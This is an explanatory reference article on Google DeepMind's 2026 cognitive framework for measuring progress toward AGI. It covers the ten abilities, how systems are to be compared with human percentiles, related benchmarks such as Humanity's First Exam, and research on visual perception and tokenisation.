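# The ten cognitive abilities in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress toward AGI

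## What the framework is and how it chose ten abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. In March 2026, thirteen researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how close a system is to AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten abilities, from perception to social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on each.

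The paper is dated 16 March 2026. Two of its thirteen authors, the research scientist Ryan Burnell and the product manager Oran Kelly, announced it on Google's blog the next day, and the team posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May. The other authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Matthew Botvinick. The paper's subtitle is "A Cognitive Framework", but the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), gives the same paper the subtitle "A Cognitive Taxonomy".

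### A term without a fixed meaning

People who think AGI has already arrived and people who think it is decades away often argue from much the same evidence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that they disagree because the term "AGI" has no single, stable meaning.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies might set off arms races. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Burnell and colleagues quote the definition but leave out "industrial or military" without marking the cut, which makes his idea look more civilian than it was.

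Legg arrived at the same phrase independently a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" when he emailed friends for a less controversial title and settled on Legg's suggestion. Burnell and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001 and Goertzel to "2002 or so"; Pei Wang's overview of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, dates the start of work on the book to 2001. Goertzel liked that the phrase echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on testing it in people.

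DeepMind's earlier attempt to define AGI used a scale. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its contemporaries therefore counted as "Emerging AGI", because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

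But "most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which tasks. Morris and colleagues had themselves criticized Legg's old description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". They chose adults who have the relevant skill as the people, but left the tasks to future benchmarks. Their scale also had only two levels of breadth, "narrow" and "general". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found the two-way choice too crude.

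Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2023 framework, also co-wrote the 2026 one, which addresses both points. It specifies what the tasks should cover and replaces a single judgment of breadth with ten separate comparisons.

### The ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues call the ten items "faculties". The announcement uses "abilities", a plainer word for the same thing. An appendix to the paper divides each into narrower skills, or sub-abilities.

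| Ability | Definition | Examples of sub-abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing sensory information from the environment | Recognising objects; understanding speech |
| Generation | Producing outputs such as text, speech, movements and computer actions | Choosing apt words; using tools |
| Attention | Focusing cognitive resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or task demands | Ignoring distractions; shifting focus |
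| Learning | Acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction | Forming concepts; learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Knowing facts; remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and making inferences by applying logical principles | Deduction; analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing about one's own cognitive processes, and monitoring and controlling them | Judging how likely one's answer is to be right; noticing errors |
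| Executive functions | Abilities that make goal-directed behaviour possible | Planning; suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain | Solving mathematical problems; forming scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Working out what others believe; negotiating |

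Burnell and colleagues treat the first eight as basic building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite abilities that require a system to use several of the basic ones at once. According to the appendix, solving a problem involves representing it (perception), retrieving relevant knowledge (memory), breaking it into sub-goals and planning a sequence of steps (executive functions), and carrying out the plan (reasoning and generation). They list problem solving separately because a system might do well on each part and still combine them badly, which eight separate scores would not reveal.

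The split between basic and other abilities is not strict, because a basic ability can draw on others in the list. Executive functions, for example, are a basic ability that includes working memory, the capacity to manipulate information in the mind, as in mental arithmetic. The appendix describes working memory as drawing on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the eight basic abilities overlap and build on one another.

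### What a system does, and not how

Every definition in the table describes what a system can accomplish without specifying how. Burnell and colleagues cite David Marr for this distinction. Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in a 1982 book that an information-processing device needs to be described at three levels.

Marr's example was a cash register, which the teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes at three levels. At the computational level, the register does addition. At the algorithmic level, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors. The choice of numerals also belongs to the algorithmic level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) note in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that an adding machine may use Arabic, Roman or binary notation and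 still be an adding machine. Two registers can therefore match at the computational level and differ at the other two.

The framework assesses what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. If one system recalls a fact from its trained weights and another recalls it equally well from notes it wrote to itself, they get the same score. The appendix applies this rule quite strictly to memory, setting aside the familiar distinction between short-term and long-term memory because it describes mechanisms of the human brain. The definition of reasoning departs from the rule by saying that automatic pattern matching would not typically count, which makes how a system reached its answer relevant.

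The rule is older than the framework. Morris and colleagues made it the first of their six principles in 2023, and concluded from it that an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. They also read Gubrud's definition as partly about process, because it mentions the brain's complexity. But Gubrud went on to write that such systems don't have to be modelled on the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is whether they can take over the work.

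The framework mostly leaves out the "why" in Marr's top level of analysis. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that this level covers both what a device does and why, and that most commentators forget the second half. For the cash register, the "why" is a set of facts about shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which the goods are rung up should not change the bill. Addition obeys these rules, unlike multiplication. A comparable argument for attention would be that any system with limited resources in a complicated environment has to select what to process. The appendix has a sentence to roughly that effect, and another on why a system in a changing environment needs to learn. Such reasons would apply to a machine as much as to a person, but they are brief, and most of the support for the list comes from research on people.

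### How psychologists tell abilities apart

Burnell and colleagues say the research they draw on comes from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational modelling. They do not mention factor analysis, a statistical technique that some of the works they cite depend on.

Researchers who study patients look for dissociations, cases in which one ability suffers and another does not. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire taught people with amnesia to read mirror-reversed words. The patients improved as fast as people with healthy memories and kept the skill for at least three months, although their memory for facts and events was poor. This suggests that learning a skill and learning a fact depend on at least partly different things. But remembering facts may simply be harder, so that any damage shows up there first. Finding other patients with the opposite pattern rules out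 that explanation, so psychologists give more weight to the two patterns together, called a double dissociation, than to either alone.

Experiments can separate the same two things in healthy people. In a study published in 1989 by Daniel Willingham, Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer, volunteers pressed keys in response to a signal whose position followed a repeating sequence. Some got faster at the sequence while showing little or no knowledge of it that they could put into words. Because the volunteers had no brain damage, the result does not depend on how an injured brain reorganises itself.

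Brain imaging shows which regions are active during a task, or which are active together. Thomas Yeo and colleagues (2011) scanned 1,000 people and grouped regions of the cortex whose activity rises and falls together. Their coarser map has seven networks, including one for vision and two that they associated with attention. Imaging is weaker evidence than a dissociation, since a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

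Factor analysis works from test scores alone. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, two of vocabulary (A and B) and two of rotating shapes in the mind (C and D). The two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.64, and so do the two rotation tests, but each vocabulary test correlates with each rotation test at only 0.16. Could a single ability explain all four? If so, each test would have a loading, a number for how strongly its scores reflect that ability, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. It would follow that

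r(A,B) × r(C,D) = r(A,C) × r(B,D),

because each side multiplies the same four loadings. The left side is about 0.41 and the right about 0.03, so one ability will not do. Two will. Give every test a loading of 0.8 on its own ability and let the two abilities correlate at 0.25. Tests of the same kind should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests of different kinds at 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16, which are the numbers we started with. The remaining link of 0.25 between the two abilities is the kind of pattern from which psychologists infer a general factor, g. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a rival list of ten components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built largely in this way.

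All of this evidence comes from people. Amnesia can take away facts and leave skills because of how human brains are organised, but the abilities of a neural network trained on text may not be divided in the same way. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for artificial systems, and that these systems will probably have processes that people lack.

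The researchers also don't argue for each ability individually. They cite sources for each, often review articles or textbooks; the definitions of reasoning, executive functions and social cognition all cite the *Annual Review of Psychology*. These citations show that psychologists study something under that name, but not that it is separate from the other nine abilities or that a general intelligence needs it. The researchers do occasionally give an argument. In the appendix, for example, they distinguish learning from memory by how each fails. A system that cannot take in a correction has failed to learn, while one that takes it in and later loses it has failed to remember.

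Burnell and colleagues say more about why they left some things out. Speed of response matters in a self-driving car, but it depends on hardware and networks as well as cognition, so they would measure it alongside the ten abilities. They doubt that anyone can isolate creativity objectively, and think the list already covers much of it through flexible thinking, knowledge and problem solving. They leave propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, to separate tests because these concern what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

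Google DeepMind's researchers "hypothesize" that the ten abilities are important. They predict that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. If a system scored far below most adults on attention but could still do everything that most adults can do, there would be little reason to keep attention on the list. The researchers add that much of the work of connecting each ability to performance outside the laboratory has yet to be done.

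## How a system is to be tested and compared with people

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure for checking whether a system is weak in any of the ten abilities. Testers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks that covers every ability, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, for each ability, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The ten percentages together form the system's cognitive profile. The proposal leaves some important choices open, including how many people to test and how to combine scores from different tasks.

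### Choosing the tasks

The tasks have to meet five requirements. One is that each task should target a single ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. If testers present a memory test as a blurry photograph of a page, a system may fail it because it can't read the page. Targeting a single ability is harder for the two composite abilities, problem solving and social cognition, where a low score is hard to interpret without the scores on the other eight.

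Testers should also keep the questions private, because a system trained on the answers can repeat them without having the ability being tested. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Privacy and outside auditing are awkward to combine when a company's model is closed, because an outsider usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, where staff could in principle read them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that addresses this problem by using cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models easier to trust.

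The other two requirements are that tasks vary in difficulty and in format. Difficulty should range from tasks that nearly everyone finds easy to ones that challenge the most capable people, partly because AI systems fail some tasks that people find easy. Formats should include multiple choice and open answers, text and images, and single questions and longer exchanges. A quirk of one format can raise or lower scores, for people as well as machines, and using several formats makes that quirk less likely to decide the result.

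### The human sample

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability, but limit it to adults with this schooling so that the results bear on real-world situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education. Participants should work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and tools.

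The schooling requirement probably raises the bar, since it excludes adults who left school early. The bar also depends on where the people live, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify which population the sample should represent.

The 2023 scale instead compared systems only with adults who already have the relevant skill, which makes a large difference for specialised skills. If one adult in a hundred can write a computer program, a system that can only just write one would outperform 99% of a general sample, although it would be no better than the weakest programmers. To reach the 99th percentile on the 2023 scale, it would have to outperform 99% of programmers.

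### Turning scores into percentiles

The paper contains no worked numbers, so here is an example made up for this reference. A thousand people take the attention tasks, and a system outperforms 820 of them. It is at the 82nd percentile of the sample. A different thousand people would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error shows roughly how different. For a proportion it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

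where p is the share of people the system outperforms and n is the number of people. With p = 0.82 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The table adds a system at the median and one at the 99th percentile.

| People outperformed, of 1,000 | Standard error | 95% interval for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |
| 820 | 1.2 points | 80% to 84% |
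| 990 | 0.3 points | 98.2% to 99.5% |

The estimate at the 99th percentile is the most precise in percentage points. But near the top, people want to know how many humans are still better than the system, and that number is uncertain because only ten people in the sample are better. The interval is compatible with anything from one adult in 200 to one in 55 being better.

Easy tasks cause a different problem, because many people can tie for the top score. If 950 of the 1,000 people get full marks on a set of easy tasks, a system that also gets full marks outperforms only the other 50, so counting only the people it outperforms puts it at the 5th percentile. Adding harder tasks makes ties rarer, but testers would still need a rule for them, and Burnell and colleagues don't give one.

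They do discuss how to get from many task scores to one score per ability. The simplest way is to average. They suggest that item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use for large exams, could give more robust results. In its simplest version, every test-taker has an ability θ and every question has a difficulty b, on the same scale, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

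Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain everyone's right and wrong answers. This allows comparisons between people who took different questions, since six out of ten on a hard set indicates more ability than six out of ten on an easy one. Fuller versions of the model also estimate how sharply each question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and give less weight to questions that separate them poorly.

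However, these models normally assume that a question is equally hard for everyone of the same ability. If a question that people find trivial has a difficulty of −2, and a system's other answers suggest an ability of 2, the formula gives the system a 98% chance of answering correctly. If the system regularly gets that question wrong, as AI systems do with some questions that people find easy, a single number describes its ability poorly.

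Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how uncertain each score is, whatever the method. They list three main sources of uncertainty. The first is task quality, since badly worded prompts or tasks that are too alike give little information. The second is construct validity, or whether the tasks measure the ability they are supposed to measure. The third is randomness in the system, which may answer the same question differently each time, especially when the task has many steps. They do not list the size of the human sample, which produced the intervals in the table.

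### Beating the median on all ten

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that scores below the human median on one or more abilities "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They don't say which of these profiles would count as AGI.

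Half of people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, the share of people above the median on all ten would be ½ multiplied by itself ten times, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so being above the median on all ten abilities is more common than it would be if the scores were independent. Suppose a person's score on each ability is G + S, where G is a general component shared by all ten scores and S is specific to that ability. Let G and the ten values of S be independent draws from the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Half the variation in each score is then shared, so any two abilities correlate at 0.5. The person is above the median on an ability when G + S is above zero, which means S is greater than −G. They are above the median on all ten when −G is smaller than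 every value of S. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, −G is like another draw from it, so each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −G is the smallest is therefore 1 in 11.

So beating the median on everything is much harder than being an average person, who would be above the median on about five abilities and below it on the rest. If a score below the median on even one ability is a significant cognitive weakness, ten adults in eleven have one under the correlated model, and nearly everyone does if the abilities are independent. (How strongly they correlate in people is a matter for the section on how separate the ten are.)

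The claim that a system above every median can match half the sample also needs qualifying. It is true for each ability separately, but the people the system outperforms on attention may not be the same people it outperforms on memory. A system just above the median on everything is at least as good as a particular person on all ten abilities only if that person isn't clearly above the median on any of them. By the same arithmetic, this is true of about one person in 11 or one in 1,024, depending on how strongly the abilities correlate. The claim about the 99th percentile needs less qualification. At most 1% of people outperform such a system on each ability, so at most 10% outperform it on at least one ability, however the abilities correlate.

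The paper is also slightly inconsistent about this top profile. The main text uses panel C of Figure 2 to illustrate the 99th percentile, but according to the caption, that panel shows a system that outperforms the best person in the sample on every ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, a system at the 99th percentile could still score below ten of them. Burnell and colleagues explain in a footnote that they prefer the percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A maximum also depends on how many people take part. The best of 100 people is typically around the 99th percentile of the population and the best of 1,000 around the 99.9th, so a laboratory could make the stricter test easier by recruiting fewer people.

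### Testing a model or a whole system

Most AI products combine a model with a harness, which may include standing instructions, web search, other tools and a way to call on other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues think testers should assess the whole system, including any built-in tools, and add that the human brain also has distinct parts. They expect isolating the model to become less and less practical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work internally and the parts may be hard to separate. They also expect it to become less informative, because the model alone would not perform as the deployed system does.

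The DeepMind researchers acknowledge a drawback to scoring the whole system. The intelligence attributed to a model then depends on what someone has built around it (its harness), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect can be large. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of interactive puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the harness.

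Burnell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches. They say the people in the human sample should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well people search too, and still doesn't measure anyone's memory. To measure memory, the testers would have to switch off the search tool, and then they would no longer be testing the system that customers use. Burnell and colleagues leave the decision about whether to allow search to be made separately for each test.

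This seems to clash with the rule that only what a system does should count, since a system gets full credit for a fact it looks up in its own notes but not for one it looks up on the internet. The difference may be that the framework defines memory to include storing information, and a system that finds a date on somebody else's web page has only retrieved it.

### A competition to build the missing tests

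Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough for their procedure. They consider some tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge useful, but many of the high-quality ones are fully public, so systems may have trained on the answers. There are far fewer tests to choose from for other abilities, and the paper lists metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as examples. In the announcement, Burnell and Kelly added executive functions to this list and invited the public to design tests for all five in a competition on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform.

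The contest accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and offered $200,000 in prizes. The two best entries in each of the five tracks would win $10,000 each, and there were four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants could build their tests on a new Kaggle service, Community Benchmarks, and run them on a range of leading models.

The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. Eros GenAI won a grand prize for a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece is mostly about another grand prize winner, whose entry commenters on the forum Hacker News called "blatant AI slop". It offers no evidence beyond the commenters' impressions. Even if AI did write the entry, that wouldn't settle whether the test works.

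In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, one of the winners in the executive functions track, describes simple games on which some leading models did surprisingly poorly. Five people tried the harder games and found them quite trivial. That is useful to know, but five people are far too few for a human baseline, because the standard error of a median system's estimated percentile would be 22 percentage points.

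zxsimon also has doubts about what such tests can show. A model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out what the model can do, as well as on the ability itself, so ideally testers would try many prompts and report a range. And psychologists have spent decades studying how people's test scores relate to their success at work, while little research of that kind exists for language models. The further a test is from the real job, zxsimon argues, the weaker the link is likely to be. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this. They regard cognitive tests as a complement to trying a system out on the actual work, and they call that kind of trial "absolutely critical" before deployment.

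A public competition also makes it harder to meet the requirement to keep questions private. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from Kaggle said its hackathons are partly meant to produce open-source results that people other than the entrants and organisers can use. Once the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Tests that generate new questions each time reduce this risk, although a system can still learn the general strategy.

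### Answering correctly every time

In November 2026 a group that included Burnell and Kelly published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has the narrower aim of testing whether models get simple questions right every time. The group gave 18 models 544 questions, many of them about images. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge.

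The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right on repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. The highest pass rate was 92.4%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the smaller, faster models did far worse, and the lowest pass rate among the leading companies' models was 18.6%.

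The best models' errors must cluster in particular families rather than occur at random. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right, across four attempts at each of four variants, for only 61% of families. The best models did much better than that. Consistent with this, Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where giving a model more time to reason helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

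Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they included a seed question in the exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that failing it would look absurd. These figures therefore don't show how often models fail at simple questions in general.

The exam measures how much a system's performance varies between attempts, which a percentile can hide. The framework treats this variation as noise that makes a score less certain. Kelly and colleagues measure it because a company can't hand a task over to a system that succeeds on most attempts and fails unpredictably on the rest. They also tested models without tools or a harness so that the results would reflect the model alone. Burnell and colleagues had argued in March that this kind of testing would become less informative, but it has obvious advantages for finding out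 whether the model itself can do a task such as counting coffee mugs.

The group did follow the framework's advice on privacy. It published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private.

### Claims of AGI that named no test

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a little more tentative, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, pointed out that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

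The society therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with the help of tools. The society took these and other results as evidence on several components of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had tested Astra directly on other components. The percentages are also hard to compare, because a system can score higher on one test than on another without being better at the first task relative to people.

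Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The society argued that an ability shown by one of a company's systems doesn't automatically belong to another. A cognitive profile likewise has to describe a single system, so a laboratory could not take its perception score from one model and its reasoning score from another and call the result general.

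The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and success on at least eight would be strong evidence that a system is general. The framework has no such pass mark, but a full profile would at least show which abilities a claim like Huang's is based on. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of three hypothetical systems, and the human scores in them are hypothetical too. The Kaggle competition asked for tests of only five of the ten abilities, and Humanity's First Exam covers parts of a few. To profile Astra, testers would need tasks for all ten abilities and a representative sample of adults to complete them.

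## Perception

Burnell and colleagues sort perception by sense and describe three senses in detail: vision, hearing and, for AI systems, text. They divide each into low-level sub-abilities, which detect surface features with little regard to meaning, and high-level ones, which interpret those features.

| Sense | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Detecting brightness, edges, colour, depth, motion and simple shapes | Recognising, locating and counting objects; understanding scenes and videos; reading |
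| Hearing | Detecting loudness, pitch, rhythm and direction; separating sounds and words | Understanding speech; recognising speakers and sounds |
| Text | Telling symbols apart; splitting characters into words | Understanding language and code |

The framework also lists touch, smell and temperature, which could help a system that cooks or works in a factory, but gives no details because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. A footnote adds that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. That seems right, since deaf and blind people are no less intelligent than anyone else, but it leaves open how testers should score a system that cannot hear.

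Burnell and colleagues call the line between low-level and high-level perception "somewhat fuzzy". For example, finding where one word ends and the next begins counts as high-level in vision but low-level in hearing and text. They draw the line anyway because brain damage can impair one level while sparing the other, citing *Visual Agnosia*, a 1990 book by the neuropsychologist Martha Farah.

### Seeing without recognising

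People with visual agnosia fail to recognise things by sight, although their eyesight, language and general mental ability are good enough for the task. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* distinguishes two forms. In associative agnosia, a person perceives an object well, but seeing it doesn't bring to mind what it is. In apperceptive agnosia, the perception itself is faulty.

*Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman who, after a stroke, could copy line drawings precisely but could not name the objects in them. She must have seen the lines to copy them, so something went wrong at a later stage. She could still recognise real objects and photographs of them, perhaps because these offer more clues than outlines do.

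LG, a man discussed in papers by several research groups, has had trouble recognising objects and faces since early childhood. *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences in an individual* reports his test results at age 24. He named 45 of 54 pictures in a standard naming test, which is within the normal range. But he scored only 12.5 out of 30 on the Hooper test, in which people identify familiar objects from drawings cut into scattered pieces. He also had difficulty with overlapping drawings.

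LG's trouble seems to lie between the two levels, in mid-level vision, where pieces are grouped into wholes. The framework has no such level. The older division of agnosia into two types has a similar problem, and *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* notes growing recognition that the impairment can arise at any of many steps in visual processing.

Some of these patients also have problems with simpler vision. A patient known as WH could not identify any of ten line drawings or ten real objects, but *Perception of biological motion in visual agnosia* reports that he also had poor eyesight and trouble telling colours apart. LG's low-level vision had room for improvement too, and *Training-induced recovery of low-level vision followed by mid-level perceptual improvements* reports that training it was followed by gains in his mid-level vision. Patients therefore give fairly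 good evidence that recognition can fail while simpler vision mostly survives, but much less reason to think that recognition could survive without simpler vision.

### Text as a sense

A language model usually receives text as a list of numbers, whereas people read by sight or, in braille, by touch. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, or tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers it has learned to associate with it. The vocabulary of the model Qwen3.8-27B has room for 248,320 tokens, and each embedding contains 5,120 numbers.

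Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often. Suppose its only training text is "banana" and "bandana". The most common pair is "a" followed by "n", which occurs four times, so "an" becomes a token. Now "b" followed by "an" occurs twice, as does "an" followed by "a", and joining each pair in turn produces "ban" and "ana". After these three joins, "banana" consists of those two tokens.

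Suppose a tokeniser splits "banana" into "ban" and "ana", which are tokens 6 and 7. A model that has to count the letter "a" in "banana" receives only those two numbers, which don't show that the first token contains one "a" and the second contains two. The model must have learned the spelling of each token during training, and then it has to add the two counts. Misspellings cause trouble for the same reason. The same tokeniser splits "bnaana" into four tokens ("b", "n", "a" and "ana"), so a word that looks almost the same to a person reaches the model as a list twice as long, with only one number in common with the original.

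A model can work around this by writing the word with its letters separated, so that each letter is its own token, or by running a short program. This may partly explain why extra reasoning time helped much more with text and symbols than with images in Humanity's First Exam.

Burnell and colleagues call tokenisation "flawed and lossy", like other kinds of perception. They also think processing text input is easier than reading, because the system doesn't have to find letters and words in an image. They therefore say an AGI should, at minimum, understand a text as well as a person who sees it on a page. It needs to master only one language, because they count further languages as memory.

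This standard is about comprehension, so a system could meet it and still miscount letters. Tests of a low-level sub-ability, telling symbols apart, would reveal the miscounting. The comparison also does not strictly follow the framework's rule that people and systems should work under the same conditions, because the person gets a page and the system gets tokens. Testers could give the system a picture of the page, but that would test its vision.

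### Testing one sense or several

The framework cites *Perception Test* (Pătrăucean and colleagues, 2023) as a useful existing benchmark. Its videos were filmed for the benchmark and draw partly on experiments with infants and on perception tests that clinicians use. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) describes three of the benchmark's question types: following an object through a shell game, counting how often someone performs an action, and recalling the order of a series of letters.

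*Perception Test 2023* (2023) summarises the benchmark's first public challenge, which had six separate tracks because no model at the time could do every kind of task in the benchmark. The tracks included tracking objects, finding when a sound occurs and answering questions about a video. The benchmark deliberately covers memory and abstraction as well as perception. A system that loses track of the cup in a shell game may have seen every frame clearly but forgotten where the object was. A low score therefore doesn't point to a single ability, although the framework requires that it should.

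The videos have sound, so testers can use them to measure how well a system combines senses. People's senses can combine involuntarily. In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald played the sound "ba" over film of a face saying "ga", and most adults heard "da". Burnell and colleagues call this ability multi-sensory integration and want testers to measure it for every combination of senses. Vision, hearing and text make four combinations (three pairs and all three together). Adding touch, smell and temperature would bring the total to 57.

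A question tests integration only if neither sense alone is enough to answer it, and test makers can easily get this wrong. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. Running each question again with one sense removed would expose this problem.

### Clinical and child-level tests

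The test batteries that clinicians use on patients like LG come with scores from healthy people, so they are convenient for comparing AI systems with humans. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used 51 clinical and experimental vision tests to evaluate three leading models of 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Where no human scores existed, the researchers collected them from 60 volunteers online.

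Clinicians usually call a result impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with the necessary human data, and Gemini on 16. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of healthy people fall below the cut-off on any one test, so a healthy person who took all 50 would fall below it on about one test on average.

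Relative to people, the models did worst on the tests that people find simplest. They recognised plain outlines and silhouettes of objects at least as well as the volunteers did, but had trouble comparing the lengths of lines and the sizes of circles. They named separate letters and shapes as well as people did, but did considerably worse when the letters and shapes overlapped. LG had similar trouble with overlapping drawings.

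The study has some weaknesses. Most of the high-level tests required naming something, while most of the simpler ones required comparing things, so the kind of answer required may explain part of the gap. Some of the clinical tests also had only five questions.

Chen and colleagues consulted children's textbooks and tests of visual development to write 388 questions that required no specialist knowledge. The questions were of 22 types, such as tracing a line through a tangle, finding the odd one out and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% overall and 20.5% on counting blocks, where the adults scored 100%.

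They also gave a 20-question version to 80 children, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. It did better than the three-year-olds, so they can't have found this set easy, although Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly". All the children came from a single school population, so the comparison by age is rough.

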